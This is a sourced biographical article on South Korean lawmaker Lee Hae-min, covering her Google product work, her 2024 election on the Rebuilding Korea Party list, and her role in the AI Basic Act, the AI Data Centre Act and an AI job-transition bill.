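# Lee Hae-min: from Google product manager to South Korean lawmaker and presidential AI secretary

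## Education and work in technology, to early 2024

Lee Hae-min (이해민, born 1973) is South Korea's Senior Presidential Secretary for AI and Future Planning, serving President Lee Jae-myung. She took up the post on 1 September 2026. From 2024 until then, she sat in the National Assembly for the Rebuilding Korea Party (RKP), the liberal party that Cho Kuk founded in March 2024. Before entering politics, she was a product manager at Google from 2007 to 2022 and then chief product officer at the Korean data company Open Survey.

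The National Assembly is South Korea's single-chamber parliament, with 300 members. Each standing committee covers one field of policy, works through bills before the full Assembly votes, and questions the ministries and agencies in that field. The presidential office, Cheong Wa Dae, is the president's staff and coordinates the ministries. Its policy chief oversees economic and social policy (Yi, 2026, *President appoints economic growth secretary as new policy chief*), and senior secretaries each cover a narrower field.

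### From Sogang University to Google

Most of the public record of Lee's early career comes from one profile on the news site ZDNet Korea, *청와대 AI 정책 맡는 이해민은 누구…구글 거쳐 국회서 AI 입법 주도* (김, 2026), published on 30 August 2026, the day the presidential office announced her nomination. Lee graduated in computer science from Sogang University in Seoul and took a master's degree in computer engineering there. She then worked as a researcher at the Korea Education and Research Information Service, a public institute for information technology in schools and universities. In 2007 she joined Google Korea as a product manager. She worked there and at Google's headquarters in the United States, where she was a senior product manager from 2018, and left the company in 2022.

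Lee's career before Google is the least documented part of this period. If Lee, born in 1973, studied without a break, both degrees would have been finished by the late 1990s, about ten years before Lee joined Google in 2007. The profile lists only one job from those years, without dates, and Lee may have held others.

First-hand material is scarce too. A brief search found no post by Lee on Google Korea's official blog, no announcement of her hiring by Open Survey, and no interview with her from before 2024. The accounts of her Google work date from after she became a politician, when a list of famous products could help her, and the reporters do not say where they got their lists. Nothing suggests the lists are false, but they are short press summaries.

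### What a product manager does

A product manager decides what a software product should do and leads it to launch, while engineers write the code. *So You Want to Work at Google*, a guide from Brandeis University's Hiatt Career Center, describes the job as a bridge between technology and business. According to the guide, product managers design services for customers, work with engineering, sales and marketing, and take the product from one stage to the next, and students can do the job without being expert coders.

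Much of a product manager's work is settling arguments. An engineer may want to delay a feature until it makes fewer mistakes, while a marketing team wants to release it before a rival does, and the product manager usually has no authority over either. As a lawmaker, Lee visited the AI company Wrtn Technologies to talk to young developers and product managers. DigitalToday reported that she told them she often had to mediate conflicts within teams preparing a new service at Google, and did this by asking which direction would benefit users most. "A single service can change the lives of 1 billion people", she said. She also compared the process of planning a service and getting it to users with that of drafting a bill and putting it into effect.

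This is the closest thing to a first-hand account of her years at Google, but it is general. In Hwang's report, she does not name a product, a dispute or a decision she made.

### The products

김 credits Lee with planning and launching the Knowledge Graph, Korean speech recognition and "mobile search optimisation", but says only that she took part in Android's launch in Korea. At headquarters she was responsible for Google Search. The profile doesn't give dates for any of this work or indicate how many other people shared it.

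**The Knowledge Graph** is Google's store of facts about things and the relations between them. AIOSEO, a maker of search-optimisation software, defines it in a glossary as structured information about people, places, organisations and events, which Google uses to put an answer directly on the results page. The difference from plain keyword matching shows up in a query such as 이순신 태어난 곳, "the place where Yi Sun-sin was born". (Yi was the admiral who fought off the Japanese navy in the 1590s.)

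A plain keyword engine finds pages that contain the three words of the query, ranks them and returns a list. Suppose one page has the sentence 이순신은 한성에서 출생했다, "Yi Sun-sin was born in Hanseong" (the old name of Seoul). It answers the question, but it uses a more formal word for being born (출생) and contains neither 태어난 nor 곳. Even the name has an extra syllable on the end, because Korean attaches particles to nouns. A strict matcher could therefore miss the page. Real search engines could handle word endings and synonyms well before the Knowledge Graph, but they still returned pages, and the user had to open one and read it.

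With a graph, the engine looks up things instead of matching strings. It matches 이순신 to the admiral's entry, recognises 태어난 곳 as one way of asking for the relation "place of birth", follows that relation to the entry for Hanseong, and displays the name. The entries also help with ambiguity. One of the admiral's officers had a name spelled the same way in the Korean alphabet, though with different Chinese characters. The graph has a separate entry for each man, with his own dates and relations, so the engine has to choose between them instead of treating both as one string, as a keyword engine would.

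Google introduced the Knowledge Graph in the United States in 2012, about five years after Lee joined the company. The profile does not specify whether she worked on the system as a whole or on its Korean version. She more likely worked on the Korean version, since she had joined the Korean office and her first recorded headquarters post dates from 2018, but no source confirms this.

**Korean speech recognition** is much better documented. Google launched Korean voice search on 16 June 2010, after English in 2008 and Chinese and Japanese in 2009. That month, the company's Korean blog carried an account of the work signed by Google's speech researchers Mike Schuster and Martin Jansche (Google, 2010).

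The system had three main parts. An acoustic model, trained on a large body of recorded Korean speeches and their transcripts, estimated which sounds the user had made. A dictionary linked sounds to words. A language model, trained on Korean search queries, estimated which words were likely to occur together. The system used all three to pick the most probable query, which it showed with the search results. The team also had native speakers read popular queries aloud in restaurants, on the street and in cars, so that the system would work in the places where people use phones.

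The team used the same method as for English but faced difficulties specific to Korean. Few ready-made pronunciation dictionaries existed, so the team had to build pronunciations for hundreds of thousands of words, which went fairly quickly because Korean spelling follows sound closely. Written Korean puts spaces between words, but people often leave them out when typing queries, which fills the vocabulary with long run-together strings. The team split these into smaller units using a statistical technique from its Japanese system. Numbers were also difficult because a speaker may read 2010 as "two thousand ten" or digit by digit as "two-zero-one-zero". Names such as MP3 and KBS2 mix letters and figures, and Koreans do not always read them the way English speakers do.

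English words inside Korean sentences were another difficulty. Someone looking for the sixth season of the American series *NCIS* might say the number in Korean (*yuk*) or in English (*sikseu*), and the team could not treat only one as correct, so it judged the system by whether the user seemed to reach the right results page. The recogniser did well with cities, shops and celebrities such as the figure skater Kim Yuna, but still did badly with the names of ordinary people, which seldom turn up in searches.

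Voice typing followed in October 2010. Schuster and Nakajima (2010), again on Google's Korean blog, explained that Korean was the second language after English to get it, and that it needed different training from voice search. A voice search can still lead the user to the right page when a word or two comes out wrong, but every wrong word in a dictated email stays on the screen. Dictated sentences are also longer than queries, so the team trained the system on millions of conversational sentences, along with text from web pages, blogs and news stories.

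A product manager would normally have a say in several of these choices, especially the decision to judge an ambiguous query by where the user ended up. Whether Lee had a say in that decision is unknown. Two researchers signed the first post, and a researcher and a software engineer signed the second. Neither post names Lee or any other product manager, but this is only weak evidence against her involvement, since technical posts usually credit the people who built the models. The detailed sources cover the product, while the account of her part in it comes from the ZDNet Korea profile. The same is true of later developments, such as the Seoul press event described in BusinessKorea's *Voice Features*, where Google Korea presented spoken answers to spoken questions and voice commands for sending messages, making calls and setting reminders.

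Lee's work on **mobile search and Android** dates from the same years. The first Android phones went on sale in South Korea in early 2010, a few months before voice search launched. 김 does not explain the loose phrase "mobile search optimisation", which normally means adapting search to small screens, slow typing and users who are out and about. Voice search was part of that effort. In Schuster and Jansche's opening example, a football fan watching the World Cup with friends wants to know how to turn down the noise of the vuvuzelas, and can ask a phone faster than he can type. A national Android launch involves phone makers, mobile carriers and many Google teams, so "took part" could describe a large or small role.

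In Korean press usage, being responsible (담당) for **Google Search** can mean running it or simply having it as one's assignment. Search has many product managers, and a senior one would ordinarily look after some part of it. No source identifies which part was Lee's. She left Google in 2022, before the more recent changes to Korean search. Google introduced AI-written search answers in Korean in September 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Google says new Korean AI Mode will upend nation's search ecosystem* (2025), and brought spoken conversations with Search to Korea in March 2026, according to Design Compass' *Google Search Live, released in Korea as well* (2026).

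DigitalToday's Hwang lists Google Maps, strategy for "Google Desktop Search", and the planning of vertical search, meaning search within one kind of material such as news or images. In the English version of the article, "Desktop Search" could mean Google's former program for finding files on one's own computer, or ordinary web search on desktop machines rather than phones. None of the three items appears in ZDNet Korea's list. The two lists are compatible, since fifteen years is long enough for all of this work, but neither confirms the other.

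### Engineer or product manager, and for how long

Lee joined Google Korea as a product manager in 2007 and was a senior product manager at headquarters from 2018, according to 김. Some descriptions call her a former Google engineer, but none of the sources used here shows her in an engineering job at the company. The mix-up is understandable, since both her degrees are in computing and one is in computer engineering.

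Lee was educated as an engineer, but there is no record of her working as one, either at Google or before it. Her only recorded job before Google was as a researcher at the education institute. Korean institutes give that title (연구원) to many kinds of staff, including people who build software, so she may have done technical work there.

Lee worked at Google for about 15 years, judging by ZDNet Korea's dates of 2007 to 2022. Those dates allow for between just over 14 and just under 16 years, and 김 writes "more than 15 years", which fits if she joined early in 2007 and left late in 2022. Hwang's figure of "nearly 20 years" appears too long. Google Korea marked its twentieth anniversary in 2024, according to Deloitte's *Google Korea 20주년 기념 파트너십 리포트* (2024), so even someone who joined in its first year would have had about 18 years there by 2022, and Lee joined three years after the office opened.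 Hwang's figure may be a rounding of her whole career in technology, including the research institute and Open Survey, but that is a guess.

### Open Survey

After Google, Lee took a higher-ranking job at a far smaller company, Open Survey. She became its chief product officer, the executive in charge of which products a company builds and what they do. Hardly anything is on record about her work there. She left Google in 2022 and the RKP recruited her in early 2024, so she cannot have stayed much more than two years.

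*靑, 신임 '국가AI정책비서관'에 이지수 전 삼성전자 상무 임명* (문, 2026), a news item on a later appointment to the presidential office, merges her two employers, Google and Open Survey, into "Google Open Survey", which wrongly implies that she was a chief product officer at Google. *Lee Hae-min on nomination as Cheong Wa Dae AI chief* (Kim, 2026) lists the two companies separately, but its English text calls her "he", as does DigitalToday's.

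## Entry into politics and the April 2024 election

Lee entered politics through a new party started by Cho Kuk, a former law professor and justice minister. Cho announced on 13 February 2024 that he would start the party, and it held its founding ceremony on 3 March, 38 days before the 10 April election.

### The founding of the RKP

Cho campaigned against President Yoon Suk Yeol, a career prosecutor who had been prosecutor general before running for president. South Korean prosecutors both investigated crimes and brought charges, and liberals had long wanted to reduce those powers. Cho took up that reform when he became justice minister in September 2019, but prosecutors under Yoon were already investigating Cho's family, and he resigned after five weeks. In 2024 he called Yoon's government a "prosecutor dictatorship", and the RKP campaigned mainly on ending Yoon's presidency early.

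In February 2024 the Seoul High Court upheld Cho's two-year prison sentence and fine of 6 million won (about $4,500) for using his influence to get academic favours for his children and for interfering with a corruption inquiry, according to The Korea Times' *Cho Kuk's new party rapidly expands presence ahead of elections* (2024). Cho stayed free while he appealed to the Supreme Court. Jo Eung-cheon, a politician in a rival new party, pointed out that Cho had announced his party only five days after the ruling. Jo called it a "bulletproof" party, meaning that it existed to shield its leader, Asia Business Daily reported.

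Cho had given his critics some grounds for this. According to a briefing on Korean politics in the US register of foreign agents, FARA (2024), he hinted in November 2023 that he might run for office to recover his honour outside the courts. The personal motive doesn't rule out the political one, and voters knew about both. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in December 2024, and Cho lost his seat.

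The party's name is a play on Cho Kuk's, because *joguk* ("homeland") is spelled the same as "Cho Kuk" in the Korean alphabet. The election commission rejected the working title, Cho Kuk New Party, so at the end of February the founders settled on Joguk Hyeoksindang, literally "Homeland Innovation Party". The English name came later, and early reports about a "National Innovation Party" refer to the RKP.

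Each South Korean voter casts two ballots, one for a district candidate and one for a party list. The RKP ran only for the list seats and asked people to vote for the much larger Democratic Party in their district. On 5 March, Cho and the Democratic Party's leader, Lee Jae-myung, met and promised to work together against Yoon. As president, Lee Jae-myung would appoint Lee Hae-min in 2026. Cho said his party would act where the Democrats might be more cautious, for example by taking Yoon's wife, Kim Keon Hee, to court.

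The plan worked quickly. In a Hankook Research poll of 1,002 voters that The Korea Times published in early March, 15 per cent intended to choose the RKP's list, although only 5 per cent named it as the party they supported. The commentator Park Sang-byeong took the gap to mean that Democratic supporters were splitting their two votes. Asia Business Daily reported another poll in which the share of voters pairing a Democratic district candidate with the RKP list rose from 20.3 per cent in late February to 39.4 per cent in the next survey.

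### The second recruit

Before an election, South Korean parties present outsiders as numbered "talent recruits" (영입인재), usually at a ceremony with the party leader. Lee was the RKP's second recruit. Cho presented the first, the lawyer Shin Jang-sik, on 25 February 2024, and the third, the climate policy expert Seo Wang-jin, on 5 March, so Lee was probably recruited between those dates.

When she joined, she promised to do her best for science and technology and named three aims: building up the science and IT "ecosystem", opening public data and supporting young scientists. 김 quotes this promise but does not report why she left industry. In Korean policy talk, "ecosystem" usually means the whole chain of universities, start-ups, large firms and investors. Opening public data means letting companies and researchers reuse what the state collects, such as maps, weather records and transport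 timetables. This aim is the closest to her old work, since search engines and data companies depend on material that others have gathered.

Lee did not mention AI in her promise, though she later made her name in that field as a lawmaker. She also did not attack Yoon or his government, unlike the other two recruits. Shin promised to criticise Yoon "faster and sharper than anyone else", according to Asia Business Daily's *Cho Kuk "Recruiting Talents to Strongly Fight the Yoon Seok-yeol Administration"*. At the same ceremony, Cho said the party existed to fight Yoon's government and was looking for people who shared that goal.

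Seo's case suggests why such a party would also want a technologist. He had run the Seoul Institute, the city's think tank, and had once lived in the trees for 16 days to save a hill from developers. According to Asia Business Daily's *Seo Wang-jin, Policy Committee Chair of the Joguk Innovation Party*, he said he would use his knowledge of climate and energy to stop the government's "ignorant and incompetent governance". An expert could criticize Yoon on subjects where a lawyer had less to say. Experts also gave the party something to offer once Yoon was gone, and Cho put Seo in charge of policy.

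The RKP was probably also following a fashion when it recruited Lee Hae-min, a former Google manager, as both big parties already had recruits from the technology industry. The Democratic Party's second recruit, Lee Jae-sung, came from the games company NCSoft, and the party presented him as an expert in the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", according to Asia Business Daily's *Democratic Party's Second Talent Recruitment is Lee Jae-sung, Former NCSoft Employee*. Yoon's conservative People Power Party recruited Kang Cheol-ho, the head of the robot industry association, according to Asia Business Daily's *People Power Party recruits 'science and legal experts'*.

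She may also have suited the party's voters. Blue Roof Politics, a website on Korean politics, concluded from voting patterns that the RKP's supporters were wealthier and better educated than the Democratic Party's, and that the RKP beat the Democrats in affluent parts of Seoul's Gangnam district. But that analysis came after the election, so it can't show what Cho had in mind in February.

### The research budget

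Yoon was also vulnerable on science. The state's research and development budget for 2023 was 31.1 trillion won. Yoon complained that interest groups were sharing out the money among themselves, and in August 2023 his government proposed only 25.9 trillion won for 2024. The National Assembly restored some of the money, but the final budget of 26.5 trillion won was still about 15 per cent below the year before, the first cut in more than thirty years. The government argued that the real cut was smaller because it had moved some spending out of the research category.

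Many South Korean laboratories pay their graduate students and junior researchers out of project grants. If a project's funding is cut midway, the professor still draws a salary, but students and junior researchers may lose their stipends or next contracts. On 16 February 2024, Yoon spoke at the graduation ceremony of KAIST, the country's best-known science university. Security guards carried out a graduate who had shouted at him to restore the research budget, and video of the incident spread widely. The graduate belonged to the small Green Justice Party, so the RKP was not the only party raising the issue.

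Lee joined the RKP within three weeks of that incident. She promised to support young scientists, who had the most to lose from the cuts. A week before the election, the presidential office promised a record research budget for 2025, which suggests it also saw the cuts as a liability.

### A seat without a district

The Assembly has 300 seats, 254 for districts and 46 for party lists. The lists are closed, so voters choose a party and cannot change the order of its candidates. A party that wins 12 list seats sends its first 12 candidates to the Assembly.

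Election law requires parties to put a woman in every odd-numbered place on their lists. The RKP held an online vote in mid-March to rank its candidates, with women competing for the odd places and men for the even ones. Park Eun-jung, a former prosecutor who had worked on a disciplinary case against Yoon, came first among the women, and Lee came second, which gave her third place on the list. Cho was second on the list and Shin fourth.

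The rule makes a large difference to who sits in the Assembly. Women won 24 of the 46 list seats, compared with 36 of the 254 district seats. International IDEA's *Parliamentary election delivers landslide victory for opposition* (2024) reports a record 36 women elected, but that figure counts only the district winners.

A party's list gets seats if it wins at least 3 per cent of the valid list votes or if the party wins five districts. The National Election Commission counted 6,874,278 votes for the RKP. Daum's *Invalid proportional representation votes hit new record of 1.31 million* gives the total number of list votes as 28,344,519 and the invalid share as 4.4 per cent. That share matches the 1.31 million invalid votes only if the total excludes them. On that basis the RKP took 24.25 per cent of the valid votes, about eight times the threshold.

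Four lists qualified. The law then works out how many seats each would deserve in a fully proportional Assembly, and goes halfway towards that number:

1. Take the list's share of the votes for the four qualifying lists. For the RKP this was 26.6 per cent.
2. Multiply it by 298, which is the 300 seats minus two districts won by parties that did not qualify. This gives 79.2.
3. Subtract the districts that the party won, which for the RKP was none, and halve the result. This gives 39.6, which rounds to a claim of 40 seats.
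4. Shrink all the claims to fit. The four lists together had claims to 149 seats, but only 46 existed, so the RKP's 40 became 40 × 46 ÷ 149, or 12.35.

Each list keeps the whole number, and the seats left over go to the largest fractions.

| List | Votes | Share of the four lists' votes | Claim | Scaled to 46 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People Future Party | 10,395,264 | 40.2% | 60 | 18.52 | 18 |
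| Democratic United Party | 7,567,459 | 29.3% | 44 | 13.58 | 14 |
| RKP | 6,874,278 | 26.6% | 40 | 12.35 | 12 |
| Reform Party | 1,025,775 | 4.0% | 5 | 1.54 | 2 |

These figures match the official result. The first two lists belonged to "satellite" parties, which the People Power Party and the Democratic Party had set up to avoid the subtraction in step 3. With 161 districts, the Democratic Party would have received no list seats under this formula. The satellite parties and the RKP had no districts, so they had nothing to subtract.

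The RKP won enough votes to elect the first 12 of the 25 candidates on its list. The twelfth was Seo Wang-jin, the third recruit. By the same calculation, about 170,000 more votes would have elected a thirteenth candidate if the other lists' votes had stayed the same.

Lee's seat was never in much danger in the general election. In 2020, the small Open Democratic Party won three seats with 5.42 per cent of the list vote, according to a judgment of the Supreme Court of Korea (2021). The formula was slightly different then, but this result suggests that Lee would have won a seat with less than a quarter of the RKP's actual vote. In early March, before the party had ranked its candidates, analysts were already predicting that it would win seven to ten seats. Her election therefore depended mostly on the party's internal vote.

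The RKP did best in the south-western Jeolla region, the Democratic Party's traditional base, and won 47.72 per cent of the list vote in the city of Gwangju, according to Daum's *Cho Kuk's party a force to reckon with after dark horse victory*. Nationally, the Democratic Party and its satellite won 175 seats and the People Power Party and its satellite won 108, The Korea Times' *Main opposition secures large majority in elections, crushes ruling party* (2024) reported.

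### The Science and ICT Committee

The new Assembly's term began on 30 May 2024. On 10 June the Democratic Party used its majority to elect the chairs of 11 committees, including the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee (the Science and ICT Committee). Lee joined that committee in the first round of assignments. By her nomination in August 2026, she had moved to the National Policy Committee, which covers financial regulation and data protection.

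The Science and ICT Committee oversees the Ministry of Science and ICT, which drafts the government's AI policy and pays for much of the country's research. It also covers the space agency, the nuclear safety regulator, the state research institutes, the broadcasting regulator and the public broadcaster KBS. Lee could therefore pursue all the promises she had made on joining the party, as far as the science ministry was responsible for them. But Yoon's government and the opposition were fighting over control of the public broadcasters, and much of that fight took place in the committee, which left it less time for other work.

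A party needs 20 lawmakers to form a "floor negotiation group", and the RKP had 12. These groups negotiate the Assembly's timetable, and each has a senior member on every committee who settles the agenda with the chair. Smaller parties have neither right, and the Speaker decides which committees their members join. Cho tried to get the RKP to 20 after the election, according to FARA, but it still had 12 seats in 2026. Two days after the vote, Kim (2024) judged in *Will union of Democratic Party and rising third power happen?* that Cho would need the Democratic Party's support to get anything done.

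Lee could question ministers and agency heads on her own, including at the audit the Assembly holds each autumn. She could also propose bills, since the RKP had enough lawmakers to provide the ten signatures each bill needs. But she could not get a bill onto the agenda by herself or stop one that the Democratic Party wanted. Of the committee's 20 initial members, 11 were from the Democratic Party, seven from the People Power Party and two from small parties (Lee and the Reform Party's Lee Jun-seok).

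Her vote could still matter in one case, when the committee voted on whether to put a bill on a "fast track", which sets deadlines for each stage so that opponents cannot hold it up indefinitely. This takes three-fifths of the members, or 12 votes on a committee of 20, and the Democrats had 11.

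## Work in the National Assembly, June 2024 to August 2026

Lee sat in the Assembly for two years and three months. When the president nominated her in August 2026, she wrote on Facebook that she had passed the AI Basic Act and the AI Data Centre Act, iNews24 reported. ZDNet Korea wrote more cautiously that she "took part in" the legislation.

Both versions can be right. Each bill in the Assembly has a lead sponsor, who usually drafted it, and co-sponsors, who may only have signed it. When several bills cover the same subject, the responsible committee often merges them into one "alternative" and drops the originals. The full Assembly votes on the alternative, and each lead sponsor can claim part of the credit for the resulting law.

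### The AI Basic Act

The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) described three main parts: new bodies, including a national AI commission and a safety institute; state support for research, training data and data centres; and rules for "high-impact" and generative AI. Companies must tell users in advance that a product runs on either kind of AI, and must label generated content. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Companies offering high-impact AI also need a risk management plan, human oversight, records and, as far as the technology allows, a way to explain results. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

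Lee's best-documented contribution is the term "high-impact AI". The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"* credits her with proposing it in place of "high-risk AI", the European Union's term. The newspaper reported a question-and-answer session she gave on 28 November 2024, while the bill awaited the Judiciary Committee. She argued that rules for companies and their users can miss the people a system affects. Her example was a celebrity whose voice a company uses to train a voice model. She conceded that both terms cover much the same industries and called the difference "philosophical".

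The Act took up part of this idea by defining "affected persons" separately from users and aiming to give them a meaningful explanation of how an AI system reached its result. But her example fits the Act badly. AI counts as high-impact only in certain fields, such as energy, health care, hiring, lending and transport, though the government can add others by decree. Voice cloning isn't on the list, so the celebrity would have to rely mostly on the labelling rule for generated content and on other laws. A Canadian bill of 2022 had already used the term "high-impact system".

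The Act merged 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear whether one of them was Lee's, so her claim to have shaped the law rests mainly on the term. The Assembly passed the Act by 260 votes to one, with three abstentions. Lee had publicly defended it a month earlier and almost certainly voted for it, though press accounts do not give her vote.

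Civil society groups objected that the Act bans no uses of AI. Lee replied that regulation had to be practical and that "You cannot regulate imagination". She saw the Act as a framework to which later laws could add detail for each field, and compared it to the traffic rules that helped the car industry grow. This only partly answers the objection. The EU bans the indiscriminate collection of face images from the internet to build facial recognition databases, which companies were already doing. In South Korea, this is legal until the Assembly passes a more specific law, unless an existing one, such as the law on personal data, already forbids it.

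Others thought the Act regulated too much. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, 김 and 오마르 (2025) praised the Act's support for industry but argued that its high-impact category, labelling duty and computing threshold for large models would produce paperwork rather than accountability. Lee had said she wanted a law between the European and American approaches, so criticism from both sides was to be expected.

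When the bill reached the Judiciary Committee on 17 December 2024, members still disagreed about its scope and about copyright in training data, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. Some also objected to a clause on the science ministry's fact-finding powers. The ministry replied, much as Lee had, that later legislation could settle the differences.

Lawmakers began introducing these bills in large numbers in mid-2026. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that could threaten national security. Another, led by Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party, would add AI that assigns or manages workers to the high-impact category. 안 doesn't name Lee among the sponsors.

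### Public data and the courts

In 2024 Lee called the release of machine-readable public data the most important step for the AI industry. She had already proposed a bill to open up court judgments, and told the Asia Business Daily that she wrote it with AI in mind. South Korean courts let the public search many judgments online, but generally charge 1,000 won for each one. At that rate, a million judgments for training a model would cost a company 1 billion won.

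In July 2025, Lee proposed two bills, described in The Asia Business Daily's *Let's Boost Legal Services with AI"...Representative Lee Haemin Proposes 'Legal Tech Act'*. The first would have the government support companies that use AI to draft legal documents or predict the outcome of lawsuits, partly by opening public data to them. These companies had no clear legal basis for automated services, and the Korean Bar Association had spent years fighting online legal platforms. The second bill would open the courts' own AI tools to everyone, so litigants could see the same list of similar cases as the judge. The tool that produces this list from a case number was part of an electronic litigation system the courts had launched that January.

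Both bills follow from her 2024 promise to open public data. The difficulty is protecting privacy, because judgments describe people's debts, illnesses and divorces. Removing names does not always hide who these people are, especially from software that can compare thousands of documents.

### The October 2025 audit

A row over the chair of the Science and ICT Committee, Choi Min-hee, disrupted the committee's sessions during the Assembly's autumn 2025 audit. Critics attacked Choi because her daughter's wedding took place during the audit. The iNews24 columnist 정종오 praised Lee for continuing with detailed questions. He names three subjects but does not report her questions or the answers.

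The first issue was how to monitor spending on AI. Lee Jae-myung's government had made AI a national priority and raised the science minister to deputy prime minister. The committee therefore had more money and a more powerful minister to oversee, and had more to check, including whether several ministries were paying for the same thing.

She also asked how Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state company that runs the country's reactors, had come to settle a dispute with the American company Westinghouse in January 2025. Westinghouse had claimed that Korean reactors used its technology. Korean media later reported that the settlement ran for 50 years and required large payments to Westinghouse for every reactor South Korea exported. The government's defenders argued that without a settlement the Korean company could have lost a reactor contract in the Czech Republic.

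Her third subject was Yoon's cut to the research budget and its effects, which had concerned her since she joined the party. In April 2026, according to a ZDNet Korea headline, she criticised the Boston-Korea project as badly flawed. Under that programme, Yoon's government funded joint research with American institutions. It had increased spending on international projects while cutting many domestic ones.

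### The AI Data Centre Act

On 8 January 2026, Lee introduced a bill to promote AI data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips for training and running AI models. A large one can use as much electricity as a city. According to 김, the bill treated these centres as strategic assets on which the country's industrial competitiveness and security depend. Lee argued that South Korea could not compete by building models alone and also needed data centres, power and software.

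The security argument has some merit, since a country without its own data centres has to rent computing power abroad and could lose access in a crisis. But data centres in South Korea would still need foreign suppliers for most of their AI processors, so the Act can reduce the country's dependence on foreign suppliers but not end it.

Others had proposed such a law before Lee. A month earlier, the Assembly had held a hearing on three competing drafts (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea lawmakers fast-track legislation to support AI data centers*). The committee eventually merged six bills: Lee's, four from the Democratic Party and one from the People Power Party. Lee's bill had more signatures than the RKP had lawmakers, so at least one signatory came from another party.

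The Assembly passed the merged law on 7 May 2026, and the government promulgated it in June. It takes effect in March 2027. The table compares Lee's bill with the final Act. It is based on Digital Policy Alert's summary of the bill, *Special Act on Promotion of Artificial Intelligence Data Centres*, and the law firm Shin & Kim's explanation of the Act, *인공지능 데이터센터 산업 진흥에 관한 특별법 국회 본회의 통과* (2026).

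| Subject | Lee's bill | AI Data Centre Act |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | One point of application | One application to the science minister, with deadlines |
| Assessment of the effect on the power grid | Exemption | Exemption outside the capital region |
| Buying power directly from producers | Allowed for centres outside the capital region | Allowed from renewable producers |
| Building rules | Exemptions for lifts, parking and artwork | Adjusted standards for matters such as lifts and parking |
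| Money | Tax reductions for construction | General basis for state funding |

Much of her bill survived in some form, but the wording may not have come from her, since the other bills had the same purpose and probably shared several of these provisions. The law's best-known feature, the deadline for permits, is not in the summary of her bill.

A company applies to the science minister for all its permits at once, and each responsible authority has a fixed time to review its part. The limit is 150 days for the grid assessment and 90 days for consultation on the energy plan. If an authority has not refused by the last day, its part counts as approved from the next day. A centre in Seoul might wait 150 days for the grid assessment, while one in Jeolla would skip it, so the 90-day consultation could be the longer of its remaining steps.

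The main objection concerned electricity. Lawmakers had discussed letting centres outside the capital region buy power directly from plants burning liquefied natural gas, because these can run at any hour, unlike solar farms. Critics feared that tying plants to individual customers would burden the national grid, and the Judiciary Committee dropped the clause. Lee's bill would have let power companies supply centres directly, and its summary did not limit this to renewable energy. On this point, the Act is closer than her bill to her 2024 position that data centres should run on renewable power.

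The grid exemption is open to a similar objection. The assessment checks in advance whether the network can handle a very large new customer, and lines outside the capital can be overloaded too. Supporters replied that data centres were crowding into the Seoul area and that operators needed a reason to build elsewhere. This is a reasonable argument for speeding up the assessment in the provinces, but a weaker one for abolishing it there.

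Residents of Goyang and Gimpo, two cities near Seoul, fought planned data centres over noise, heat and high-voltage cables. The deadline covers building permits, among others, so a city can still refuse a permit but can no longer stop a project by not answering.

### Party work and meetings with industry

Lee chaired the RKP's special committee on AI. A party with 12 lawmakers cannot staff a large policy office, so she probably had much freedom to set its position on AI. 김 reports that she held a forum at the Assembly in April 2026 on building an "open AI ecosystem". "Open" usually refers to AI models that anyone can download, adapt and run, which lets small companies build products without training a large model themselves.

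She visited Wrtn Technologies while she was still on the Science and ICT Committee. Most of the employees she met were in their twenties and thirties and worked on AI agents, character chatbots, programming tools or marketing. They asked how product managers should set priorities and what careers they could expect in the industry. According to Hwang, she told them that technology should not be "an object of political strife". Her bills mostly avoided such strife. Both big parties supported the AI Basic Act and contributed to the AI Data Centre Act, though her last major bill was more divisive.

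### The AI transition bill

On 14 August 2026, Lee introduced a bill with Lee Ju-hee of the Democratic Party to deal with AI's effects on jobs. Its Korean title refers to a "basic society", President Lee Jae-myung's term for a state that guarantees everyone a decent minimum in areas such as income, housing and care.

Two short bills came with it, amending the laws on state finances and on charges. They were needed because South Korean law allows the government to set up a fund or levy a charge only if that fund or charge is on an official list.

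The main bill has four parts, as ZDNet Korea described it:

- The government would have to adopt a national strategy and a new plan every five years, covering industry, employment, welfare and education.
- People would gain a right to retraining, help in finding new work and a minimum standard of living. Regions that AI hits hard could receive special support.
- Companies would have to plan retraining and job transfers. Before job changes above a certain size, they would have to notify and consult their workers. Those that did this properly could get tax relief.
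- Companies whose use of AI or automation has a "considerable effect" on jobs or replaces workers' tasks would pay a charge into a new fund. Companies that kept their workers or hired new ones could pay less or nothing, as could those that proved they could not afford it.

The fund would pay for things such as retraining and help with re-employment.

Suppose a call-centre company with 1,000 employees installs an AI system and plans to cut 300 jobs. It would first have to check whether 300 is above the limit for notice and consultation, which the government would set later by decree. It would also need a plan to retrain the staff. Cutting almost a third of its jobs would probably count as a considerable effect, so the company would owe the charge. If it moved 200 of the 300 people into new roles, it could ask for a reduction, and the fund could help the other 100 find work. The charge can't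 be calculated because the reports on the bill give no rate.

The charge would be harder to apply if a bank that used the call-centre company bought its own AI system and ended the contract. The 300 people would lose their jobs, but their employer would have adopted no AI and the bank would have dismissed nobody. If the charge depended on each company's own workforce, perhaps neither would pay. The government could write rules for such cases, but it would then have to decide which job losses across the economy AI had caused.

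Lee defended the bill partly on economic grounds, saying that protecting jobs and people's spending power was the way for companies to keep their gains from AI. Each company saves money by replacing its own workers, but if many do so at once, they may lose customers. The charge would make each company bear part of that shared cost. The argument is strongest for shops, restaurants and banks that sell mainly to Koreans, and weaker for the big exporters, whose customers are mostly abroad.

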